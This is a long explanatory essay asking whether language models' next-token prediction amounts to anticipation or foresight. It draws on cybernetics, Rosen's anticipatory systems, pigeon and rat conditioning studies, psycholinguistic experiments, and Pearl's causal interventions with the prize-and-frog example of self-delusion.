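# Is Next-Token Prediction a Form of Anticipation?

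## The claim that predictors anticipate, and what a next-token predictor does

A language model is a computer program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the task is called next-token prediction. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are neural networks with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network over an enormous body of writing and correcting them wherever its probabilities were off. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns next-token prediction from a fixed body of text.

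Because the task is prediction, people often describe language models as anticipating things, and go on from there to the thought that the models have some kind of foresight. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Language models predict what comes next.
2. To predict what comes next is to anticipate it.
3. Anticipation is a mark of foresight.
4. So language models have a mark of foresight.

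The conclusion follows only if "anticipate" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, and the word has at least two meanings in current technical writing. In *LightMTP* (2026), a paper on training language models to predict several tokens ahead, "future-token anticipation" refers to information stored in the network. The researchers freeze a trained network, take its internal state at one point in a text, and measure how well a simple classifier can identify from that state the token two or more places later. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computers and robots, uses the word for an activity in which an agent "estimates consequences of a candidate action before commitment".

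With the informational meaning, step 2 looks nearly true by definition, but it is unclear why step 3 should hold, since many things carry information about the future without having foresight. With the agent's meaning, step 3 is easy to accept, but step 2 then means that whoever predicts the next word of a text is estimating what some action would cause, which is far from obvious.

Even under the informational meaning, step 2 does not quite follow automatically. The LightMTP paper defines an "anticipation cost", the next-token performance that a training method loses for each unit of extra information about later tokens. At the model size the paper used, adding more of that information eventually made next-token prediction worse. If predicting the next token and carrying information about later tokens trade off, they can't be the same thing.

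Few writers state the four steps explicitly, but people do hold the views on either side. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) goes further than the slogan. He starts from LaMDA, Google's 2021 next-word predictor, which could hold a conversation and pass a number of aptitude tests, and concludes that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, not a side effect of solving it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reaches a similar view through neuroscience. According to the theory of predictive coding, a brain learns by forecasting its next sensory input and correcting itself, so people are predictors too, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that they think. By contrast, Astorga and Letelier (2026), in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, class today's language models as merely reactive. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert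 Rosen's notion of an anticipatory system, roughly one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and adjusts its present state to what the model predicts.

### Why prediction came to be tied to purpose

The link between prediction and anticipation is older than language models and comes partly from gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one.

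Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this into a classification that covers both animals and machines. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as aiming at a final condition. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning that signals from the goal correct the movement along the way, and some feedback behaviour is predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. On their account, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because scent gives it information about space but not about time. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, since it heads for where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and his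 co-authors guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals.

Prediction is at the bottom of this tree. An object counts as predictive only if it is already classed as active, purposeful and responsive to feedback, so the scheme doesn't support inferring that something has purposes from the fact that it predicts. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny purpose to a clock, which runs in an orderly way but toward no final condition. The 1943 paper also doesn't mention that the stone's path depends on the thrower's own throw, whereas the cat forecasts only the mouse's path.

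Antikythera's *Cybernetics*, the chapter on this history in Agüera y Arcas's book, presents the passage about the cat as an early statement of the idea that brains are prediction machines. The chapter's example is a thermostat that accounts for the coming sunrise when controlling the heating. That is a fair extension of the 1943 scheme, but the thermostat, like the cat, already has a goal that its forecast serves.

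In the same year, the psychologist Kenneth Craik published a different account in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He counted the power to predict events among the basic properties of thought, but denied that only minds have it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is an arrangement of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of several frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does. People translate the outside process into positions of the machine's parts, run the machine, and translate the result back into tide levels. Craik hypothesized that nervous systems work in the same way, and that they are useful for the same reason that shipbuilders test a model of a liner in a tank, which is that a failed model costs less than a failed ship.

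His best-known sentence adds a condition. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality "and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. Kelvin's machine meets only half of this condition. It forecasts high water, and in ordinary English one could even say that it anticipates it, but it has no possible actions to model and so nothing to try out. Nobody credits the tide predictor with foresight, so anyone defending the slogan needs a reason to treat a language model differently. It helps to know what the model computes before looking for one.

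### Tokens, probabilities and the log loss

Software first cuts a text into tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones break into several. At each position $i$ the network computes

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability of each possible token at that position, conditional on all the tokens before it. The output is a complete list, with one number for every entry in the vocabulary, and the numbers add up to 1. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a network might put the highest probability on "be". Most current models compute the list with a transformer, a type of network in which the internal representation of each token draws on the tokens around it, weighted by relevance.

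In training, the standard measure of how bad the predicted probabilities were is the log loss, $-\log P(\text{actual next token})$, which depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. The loss grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

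In this example, the sentence is "The cat chased the mouse", each word counts as one token, and the network starts with "The". The probabilities are invented.

| Input to the network | Its most probable next token | Actual next token | Probability it gave the actual token | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | cat | 1/8 | 3 |
| The cat | sat | chased | 1/16 | 4 |
| The cat chased | the | the | 1/2 | 1 |
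| The cat chased the | mouse | mouse | 1/2 | 1 |

The losses add up to 9 bits. The product of the four probabilities is 1/512, or $2^{-9}$, so adding the losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, that product is the probability the model assigns to the whole continuation "cat chased the mouse".

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that every distribution over texts, including texts by people who plan each paragraph in advance, factors into next-token probabilities in this way. A capable enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any such distribution exactly. So emitting one token at a time is no evidence that a model's computation concerns only one token at a time. It is no evidence of the contrary either, because the chain rule guarantees that such a predictor exists but not that training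 will find it.

The log loss also favours hedging, because the ideal next-token predictor is the one whose probabilities match how the training text continues. Suppose that a certain phrase in that text continues with "mouse" 80 per cent of the time and with "ball" 20 per cent. A network that assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.72 bits, which is the lowest possible. An even split has an average loss of 1 bit, and an overconfident network that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.34 bits. Whether "mouse" would make a better or truer story affects the loss only through what the writers of the training text wrote.

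### Training on the true text, running on its own output

The network favoured "dog" in the first row of the table, but the text had "cat", so the input in the second row is "The cat". In this method, called teacher forcing, the network receives the true preceding text at every position, whatever it predicted earlier. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal definition, training searches for the weights that maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of the true tokens, with every prefix taken from the true text. This is the same as minimising the total log loss.

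During training, the network's guess therefore affects only the weights, which change slightly in response to the loss it produces. Computers process all the positions of a passage in parallel, which works only because the whole passage is there from the start and no prediction can alter it.

Running the finished model works differently. A user supplies some opening text, and the network computes its list of probabilities. Then a small program outside the network, the sampler, draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities (or, in the simplest setting, takes the most probable one). The program appends the token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats. If the text is "The" and the sampler draws "dog", the next input is "The dog". There is no training text to replace "dog" with "cat", so the network goes on to compute what tends to follow "The dog".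 This is called autoregressive generation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that critics of next-token prediction keep conflating it with teacher forcing. They are right to insist on the difference, because in generation an odd token, once drawn, stays in the text that every later prediction starts from.

The network computes the same function in training and in use. In training, its probabilities are predictions about a text that already exists, whereas in use, those probabilities and a random draw together determine what the text will be. It is therefore slightly odd to say that a running chatbot "predicts the next token", because there is no next token yet for the prediction to be right or wrong about.

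### Base models and post-trained models

Pretraining, often on trillions of words of web pages, books, articles and code, produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given an exam question, a base model may continue with the answer or with more questions, since exam papers often list one question after another.

Post-training turns a base model into one that answers prompts. Developers usually begin with curated examples of prompts and good responses. This stage still uses next-token prediction with teacher forcing, but on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. They then train on people's rankings of responses to favour output that is helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models go through a further stage that trains them to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. These later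 stages score the quality of a whole response, typically one the model itself generated, rather than how well the network's probabilities match an existing text.

Step 1 of the slogan is therefore exactly true of a base model but only loosely true of a chatbot. A chatbot still outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but post-training has shifted those probabilities away from how text in any corpus continues and toward the responses that raters rewarded.

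It is a mistake to infer from the training objective that a language model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A simple objective can produce mechanisms that are not obvious from the objective itself. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a child who learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

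Lookahead, which means computing something about tokens beyond the next one, might be machinery of this kind. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, reserves the word "anticipation" for lookahead and explains why one might expect to find it. People usually have a rough idea of where a sentence is heading before they type it, so a network that estimates their next word very well may have to compute something about their later words too. The log loss neither requires nor rules out such computation, so finding out whether trained networks do it takes experiments.

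## What anticipation involves beyond prediction

Most technical writing on anticipation starts from Robert Rosen's definition, which Astorga and Letelier adopt. In *Anticipatory Systems* (2012, first published in 1985), Rosen writes that anticipatory systems "utilize the predictions of their models to control their present behavior". The system must make a prediction, and the prediction must affect what the system does now. Kelvin's tide predictor meets only the first condition. Its pulleys turn the same way whatever water height it predicts, and the harbour master uses the prediction to move the boats.

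Rosen reached the second clause by way of a problem about causes. Strictly speaking, an anticipatory system would be one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and science rules that out because causes don't come after their effects. His way round the problem was to put a model where the future would have been. Let $x_t$ be the state of a system at time $t$, and $u_t$ whatever reaches it from outside. A merely reactive system follows a rule of the form

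$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

An anticipatory system also uses a forecast $\hat{y}_{t+k}$ of something $k$ steps ahead, which its model $m$ works out from present information:

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t, \hat{y}_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+k} = m(x_t, u_t).$$

An anticipatory system uses a forecast made in the present, so nothing travels backward in time. This also makes it hard to distinguish from a reactive system by observation alone. If we write $m(x_t, u_t)$ in place of the forecast, $g$ becomes a function of the present state and input alone, which is the reactive form. The difference is in how the system gets from input to behaviour. An anticipatory system has a forecasting part, and if that part's output changed, the behaviour would change too. Well-timed behaviour in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of anticipation. To tell the two kinds of system apart, an observer needs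 to interfere with either the forecast or the thing being forecast.

Rosen thinks much or most biological behaviour fits this definition, at every level from molecules upward, and he sets aside whether the model is a good one. One of his examples is forward activation, a chain of chemical reactions in which the first substance also speeds up the enzyme responsible for a later step. A rise in the first substance leads to a rise in the later one, and the enzyme is already working faster when that second rise comes.

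Researchers who build learning machines have made acting on a prediction part of the definition of anticipation. Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard, in the 2003 volume *Anticipatory Behavior in Adaptive Learning Systems*, count behaviour as anticipatory when it depends on predictions or beliefs about the future as well as on the past and present. Giovanni Pezzulo, writing in 2008 with Butz and others, uses "prediction" for a representation of a future event and "anticipation" for an action or decision based on that representation. In this usage, a prediction that doesn't influence any action or decision isn't anticipation.

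Butz and his co-authors also sorted anticipatory behaviour by what the animal predicts. An animal that stores fat for a winter it has never seen may predict nothing, because it evolved to do so. Other animals predict only how rewarding an action will be. Some use predictions to perceive an expected sight or sound faster, and some predict the situation that will follow and base their decisions on it. Predicting reward is the easiest of these to mistake for foresight, because a rat may have learned that pressing a lever is good without having any idea of what pressing it produces.

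Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), sorted creatures by how they find out that an action is bad. Darwinian creatures die from bad actions, so only the lineage improves. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try things and repeat whatever worked. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions inwardly first and discard some without performing them. Popper remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place, which is the same advantage Craik saw in testing a model of a ship. Dennett credited mammals, birds, reptiles and fish with some capacity to test actions this way.

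### Four stages and an umbrella

Rosen's clauses separate having a forecast from using it. Dennett's Popperian creatures add another distinction, because they forecast the results of their own possible actions, including ones they don't take. Together, these distinctions give four stages, which a rainy day can illustrate.

| | Having the forecast | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| **What will happen anyway** | Passive prediction: a forecaster who never goes out expects rain | Forecast-guided preparation: someone takes an umbrella because rain is coming |
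| **What would follow from one's own action** | Action-conditional prediction: she knows that without the umbrella she would get wet | Consequence-based selection: she takes it for that reason |

People often give a barometer as the example of passive prediction, but it does even less than the forecaster. It registers only the present air pressure, and a reader who knows that falling pressure tends to come before rain has to make the forecast. The forecaster does represent tomorrow's weather, and can be very good at it, but nothing about her own day depends on whether she expects rain or sun.

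Taking an umbrella differs from only predicting rain because the forecast changes what the person does. The forecast is still about rain, which she can't influence. Knowing that she would get wet without the umbrella is another type of forecast. It concerns a walk that may never happen, and weather records don't contain it. (Stating this difference formally is a question of how probability theory treats actions.) She can also know this and not act on it, as when she absent-mindedly leaves the umbrella in the hall.

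Forecast-guided preparation and consequence-based selection can look identical to an observer. Suppose that two people leave the house with umbrellas. Ann follows the rule "rain forecast, take umbrella" without considering what the umbrella is for. Beth has compared getting wet with staying dry. Two changes would distinguish them. If the city put a roof over the whole route, the umbrella would no longer help Beth stay dry, so she would leave it at home. She would also leave it at home in a heatwave if she welcomed a soaking. Ann would carry hers in both cases, at least until experience weakened the rule. The roof changes the link between the action and its outcome, while the heatwave changes how much the outcome is worth. Psychologists have made both kinds of change in experiments with animals.

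### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins put hungry pigeons in a chamber with a small disc, called a key, on the wall. The key lit up for a few seconds and then a feeder delivered grain, whatever the bird did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at some point in 160 trials, and most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials. Control birds, for which the light did not come before the food, did not reliably peck. Since pecking had no effect on the food, the birds apparently pecked because the light had come to signal grain.

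Williams and Williams (1969) then changed the procedure so that pecking the lit key turned off the light at once and ended the trial without food. The grain came as before if the bird did not peck. Most pigeons kept pecking, though less than birds that lost no food by pecking. If the results of their pecks had governed their behaviour, they would have stopped. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that in the first experiment only one bird collected more than 90 per cent of the available food.

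One possible explanation was that the light going out had become a reward, since on trials without a peck it went out just as the food arrived. Schwartz tested this in 1972, in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, with four pigeons that had never been in such an experiment. He lit the key for six seconds and kept it lit through the four seconds of access to grain, so the light now went out when the meal ended. For two of the birds, a peck cancelled the food but didn't turn off the light early. If the explanation had been right, pecking should have fallen away, but the four birds pecked on 47, 50, 65 and 66 per cent of trials and so lost between about half and two thirds of their meals. In the original study, 10 of the 13 birds pecked on less than 47 per cent of trials. Killeen (2003), in *Complex Dynamic Processes in Sign Tracking With an Omission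 Contingency (Negative Automaintenance)*, found that hungry pigeons went on responding for thousands of trials.

In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key colour signalled food, another signalled an electric shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked when this lost them food and did not peck when it would have spared them a shock. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pecking depends on its consequences, but it makes sense if pecking depends on what the colour predicts.

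So these pigeons have a forecast, and it changes what they do. They meet both of Rosen's clauses, yet they do not choose to peck for the sake of the result. Their forecast, "light, then food", is also true only on the trials when they don't act on it. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) describe the procedure as pitting classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another, against instrumental conditioning, in which it learns that an action produces a result.

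Some instrumental learning does occur, though. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. All eight pigeons pecked more on the white keys. Williams and Williams also tried lighting a second, harmless key alongside the one that cancelled the food. The birds moved their pecks to the harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys without a signal, the birds soon moved again.

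That may not be choosing by consequences, though it looks like it. Lesaint and colleagues simulated the birds with two learning systems and added their weighted evaluations together. One system learns what each action leads to and plans the shortest way to food. The other attaches a value to objects according to how often food follows them, and draws the bird toward the valuable ones. The planning system values approaching either key equally, because either approach can still end in food. The second system gives the harmless light a higher value, because food always follows it but follows the other light only when the bird has not pecked it. This draws the simulated bird to the harmless light, so it switches keys without forecasting what a peck would do.

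The simulated birds lose almost half of the 50 meals in a session when most of the weight is on the value of objects, but soon stop pecking when most of it is on planning. Lesaint and colleagues use this difference to explain why Sanabria and co-workers, in a similar experiment in 2006, found far less persistence than Williams and Williams had. In Sanabria's version the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two birds that Schwartz tested with a lasting light were the ones that pecked most. Perhaps individual pigeons differ in how much each system counts, as in the simulation. However, the modellers set the parameters by hand to match the general pattern of results, so the simulation shows only that such a mixture could produce the data.

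This procedure is better at detecting when consequences fail to control behavior than at proving foresight. Even a purely Skinnerian creature should give up a peck that never brings food, so a pigeon that does may simply have learned from several hundred missed meals, without looking ahead.

### Rats and a food gone bad

The rat experiments prevent the animal from learning the answer through trial and error. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the design. The rats first pressed the lever for sucrose pellets. Then, after one group ate the pellets, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which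 causes illness. A control group also got pellets and illness, but not together. Over several rounds, the first group came to eat fewer pellets than the control group. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats.

The lever delivered nothing during the test, so pressing it never led to anything unpleasant. If pellets had still come out, the rats could have pressed, got a bad pellet and pressed less afterwards, as any Skinnerian creature would. The rats in the first group had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. Neither fact alone is a reason to press less, but their behaviour changed as if they had combined the two.

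Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s make it hard to argue that rats with an aversion are just less keen on the whole apparatus. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned food pellets while the other earned a sugar solution. He paired one of the two foods with illness a single time, then let the rats choose between the lever and the chain, with neither delivering food. They did less of whichever action had earned the food paired with illness. A general dislike of the box would have reduced both actions, so the rats must have linked each action to the food it earned.

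Balleine and colleagues found a complication when they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution, such as pulling the chain and then pressing the lever. Eight of the rats got the lithium injection immediately after their only session with sugar. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, when the actions earned nothing, the immediate group performed the second action less than the delayed group but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, all the rats got the immediate injection, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less too.

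Balleine and colleagues think two processes are at work. The action closest to the food is driven by the rat's attraction to the food it expects, much as the pigeon's peck is, and that attraction weakens once the food has gone bad. The earlier action depends on how much the rat now values the food, which it learns by tasting it. If this is right, a fall in pressing after a food has gone bad isn't always evidence of consequence-based selection, because weaker attraction to an expected food would also produce it. The earlier action is better evidence, and the rats had to taste the food again before that action changed. The rats in the 1981 study had several rounds of pellets and illness, so they had tasted the food again after it first made them sick.

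Adams also found, in 1982, that rats with much more practice at the lever stop showing the effect and keep pressing for food they no longer want. An animal can therefore choose an action for its consequences at first and later perform it from habit. Because evidence of consequence-based selection applies to a particular behaviour at a particular time, it is risky to label a whole species Popperian. The same caution applies to tests of this kind on AI systems. The rats had also pressed the lever many times before the test, so they were forecasting the result of a familiar action one step ahead. A Popperian creature in Dennett's full sense would also forecast the results of actions it had never tried.

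### Listeners who are ahead of the speaker

It sounds natural to say that a person listening to a sentence anticipates the next word. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, routinely say so and measure it. The listener isn't choosing among actions, and she forecasts the same thing a language model does. If the word "anticipation" fits her, refusing to apply it to the model can look like a double standard.

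Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide ran one of the best-known experiments in 1999. People looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and several other objects while listening to a sentence. If the sentence was "The boy will eat the cake", their eyes began moving to the cake, the only edible thing in the picture, before the word "cake" began. If the verb was "move", which could also apply to the other objects, their eyes moved to the cake only after the word had begun.

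Another measure is the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard showed in 1984 that the dip is smaller when the word is more predictable. They measured predictability by cloze probability, the share of people who supply that word when asked to finish the sentence. Cloze probability is a rough human counterpart of the next-token probabilities that a language model computes.

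A smaller N400 could also mean that a likely word is easier to fit into the sentence once it has arrived, with no forecast beforehand. Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Kutas tested this in 2005. In a story about a boy who goes outside on a breezy day to fly something, someone who already expects "kite" should be surprised by the word "an", because it can't come before "kite". They reported such an effect at the article. But in 2018, Mante Nieuwland and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment in nine laboratories with over 300 people, and they found the effect at the noun and not at the article. So it is doubtful that people regularly forecast the exact form of a coming word. This doubt doesn't extend to the eye movements to the cake, which require only a forecast of the kind of thing the speaker will mention.

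Stephen Levinson has pointed out that the gap between speakers in conversation is usually about 200 milliseconds, while preparing to say even a single word takes 600 milliseconds or more. To reply so quickly, people have to start preparing their answer while the other person is still talking, which means estimating what that person will say and when they will finish.

These findings make a good case that listeners anticipate, and they show more than passive prediction. Listeners move their eyes early, or have a reply ready early, because of a word they have no control over. This is preparation guided by a forecast, like taking the umbrella. The faster recognition of an expected word is what Butz and his co-authors had in mind when they listed forecasts that sharpen perception. Psycholinguists never observe the forecast by itself, only its effect on something else the listener does.

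A defender of the wider use can answer that this is only a limit on measurement. A listener who lies still with her eyes closed may silently expect the word "cake", and it would be strange to say that she isn't anticipating it just because her eyes didn't move. That seems right, and it suggests reading Rosen's second clause a little loosely, so that the forecast has to be available to guide behaviour even if it isn't doing so at the moment. The listener passes this test because she would look at the cake if she opened her eyes. A barometer fails it because nothing in the instrument could use a forecast of rain. Whether a language model passes depends on how it works inside and what it is connected to, and can't be settled just from the fact that it outputs a probability for each possible next word.

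### Which stage counts as foresight

On the wide view, preparation guided by a forecast already counts as foresight. Rosen and Butz use the word "anticipation" in this wide sense. One advantage of the view is that it covers plants and animals without any need to show that they deliberate. Another is that it fits much of people's sensible everyday behaviour. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow it, has usually not compared the results of braking and not braking, but it would be harsh to say that she showed no foresight.

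The trouble is that, on the wide view, the enzyme in a chain of reactions and the thermostat that allows for the sunrise also count as anticipating. So do the pigeons that peck at the signal for food, although pecking stops the food from coming and loses them half their meals. Some examples that seem to support the wide view also involve a stronger kind of anticipation. A householder who boards up her windows before a hurricane can't influence the hurricane, but she is trying to keep the windows from breaking, and she wouldn't bother if the house were due for demolition.

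The narrow view counts only consequence-based selection as foresight, and Craik's condition that the organism's model should include "its own possible actions" is consistent with this. The view also fits how people praise and blame. Someone who "lacked foresight" usually failed to think about where a decision of their own would lead, and having an accurate weather forecast would not excuse them. Comparing consequences also has a practical advantage. A creature that does so can change course as soon as it learns that an action no longer works or that its result is no longer worth having, whereas one that only responds to forecasts has to make the mistake first, perhaps many times. The drawback of the narrow view is that it excludes much skilled human behaviour that practice has turned into habit, just as it excludes the overtrained rat's pressing.

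The choice between the wide and narrow views looks easier than it is because "foresee" is a weaker word than "foresight". A forecaster who never goes out can foresee rain, but we normally credit people with foresight when they act on what they foresee. Both views accept this. On the wide view, crediting a language model with foresight therefore requires showing that its forecasts guide something. On the narrow view, the forecasts must also be about what the model's own possible outputs would bring about, and the model must choose among those outputs on that basis.

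## Forecasting a stream versus forecasting the effects of one's own action

Probability theory needs one extra symbol to express the difference between Beth's forecast, that she would get wet without her umbrella, and the weather forecaster's forecast of rain. For a stream of items $x_1, x_2, \dots$, a passive predictor estimates

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

as a language model does with tokens. Some of the items may be somebody's actions. A system trained on recordings of a driver would predict the next turn of the steering wheel in the same way as the next view through the windscreen.

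An action-conditional predictor keeps its own actions apart from what it observes. If $h_t$ is the history up to now and $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, it estimates

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a))$$

for every action $a$ open to it. With ten possible actions, it needs ten forecasts, and only the forecast for the action actually taken ever meets a real outcome.

### Seeing and doing

The *do* symbol comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Pearl (2009) explains in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the vertical bar in an ordinary conditional probability means "given that we see". $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet grass})$ is the probability that it rained, given that we see wet grass, and it is higher than the probability of rain on a day we know nothing about. But suppose we wet the grass ourselves with a hose. This has no bearing on whether it rained, so

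$$P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{wet grass})) = P(\text{rain}).$$

We can't derive this equation from the ordinary rules of probability alone. We also have to know that rain makes grass wet, and not the reverse.

Pearl describes acting on something as surgery on a set of equations. A causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. To work out the effect of an action, we replace the equation for the variable we act on with the value we chose and leave the other equations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. Normally the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the meat still cooks according to the flame, but the flame no longer depends on the gas. A high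 flame is therefore evidence that the gas is on when the grill is used normally, but not when someone has made the flame with kerosene.

Randomised drug trials rely on the same idea. Outside a trial, people who take a drug may be richer or younger than people who don't, and this may affect whether they recover. In a trial, a coin flip decides who gets the drug. Since the flip doesn't depend on age or income, any difference in recovery beyond chance must come from the treatment.

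What follows an action in a predictor's training record can differ from what would follow if the predictor took that action itself. This can happen when the recorded action had a cause that also influenced the outcome. Statisticians call such a cause a confounder.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let $\Theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. $A$ is the box the expert opens and $O$ is what is inside.

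A model learns from a record of many rounds that includes $A$ and $O$ but not $\Theta$, so frogs don't appear in it. Half the rounds read "box 1, prize" and the other half read "box 2, prize".

On this record, the model can be a perfect passive predictor. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert moves, which costs 1 bit of log loss on average, and then predicts a prize with probability 1, which costs nothing. No other set of probabilities does better. The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. If the expert opened box 1, the probability that the prize was there is

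$$P(\Theta{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = \frac{P(A{=}1 \mid \Theta{=}1)\,P(\Theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(A{=}1 \mid \Theta{=}\theta)\,P(\Theta{=}\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Averaging over the two places where the prize could be then gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid A{=}1) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, A{=}1)\,P(\theta \mid A{=}1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1.$$

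The calculation for box 2 is the same.

Suppose the model now plays in the expert's place, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, so sampling an action picks a box at random. Whichever box is picked, the choice goes into the history, and the model computes the next item just as it did in training, which gives a prize with probability 1. But because the model picks blindly, it finds the prize only half the time.

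To get the right answer, we delete the rule "open the box with the prize", because that rule didn't choose this box. The coin was flipped without any connection to $\Theta$, so opening box 1 leaves the probabilities for the prize's location where they were:

$$P(\Theta{=}1 \mid do(A{=}1)) = P(\Theta{=}1) = \tfrac12,$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(A{=}1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, A{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

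The two calculations agree about what is in box 1 for each possible location of the prize. They differ only in the weights they give to the locations.

This error would lead to bad choices. Suppose the player could accept a payment worth three quarters of the prize instead of opening a box. A forecast of 1 would lead the player to open a box, even though the payment is better under the correct forecast of 1/2.

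Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, because the system treats its own action as evidence about the world. Despite the name, a model can make the error without having any beliefs, just by applying the expert's statistics to an action the expert didn't choose.

### Why feedback may not correct it

Whether a model recovers from this mistake after seeing a few frogs depends on how strongly its own actions count as evidence compared with the results. Ortega and colleagues show this with a gambling problem with five arms to pull. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. An imitator has an exact model of all this but doesn't know which arm is best.

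Suppose the imitator first pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Before the pull, arm 3 had a 1/5 probability of being the best. The table shows the calculation of this probability after the pull.

| How the imitator's own pull counts | Weight for "arm 3 is best" | Total weight for the other four arms | New probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 4 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 1/3 |
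| As an intervention | 0.25 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 1/13 |

The loss should have reduced the probability from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the imitator treats the pull as the expert's, the probability instead rises to 33 per cent, because an expert's choice of arm 3 is stronger evidence for that arm than one loss is against it. The imitator is then more likely to pull arm 3 again, and each further pull adds false evidence.

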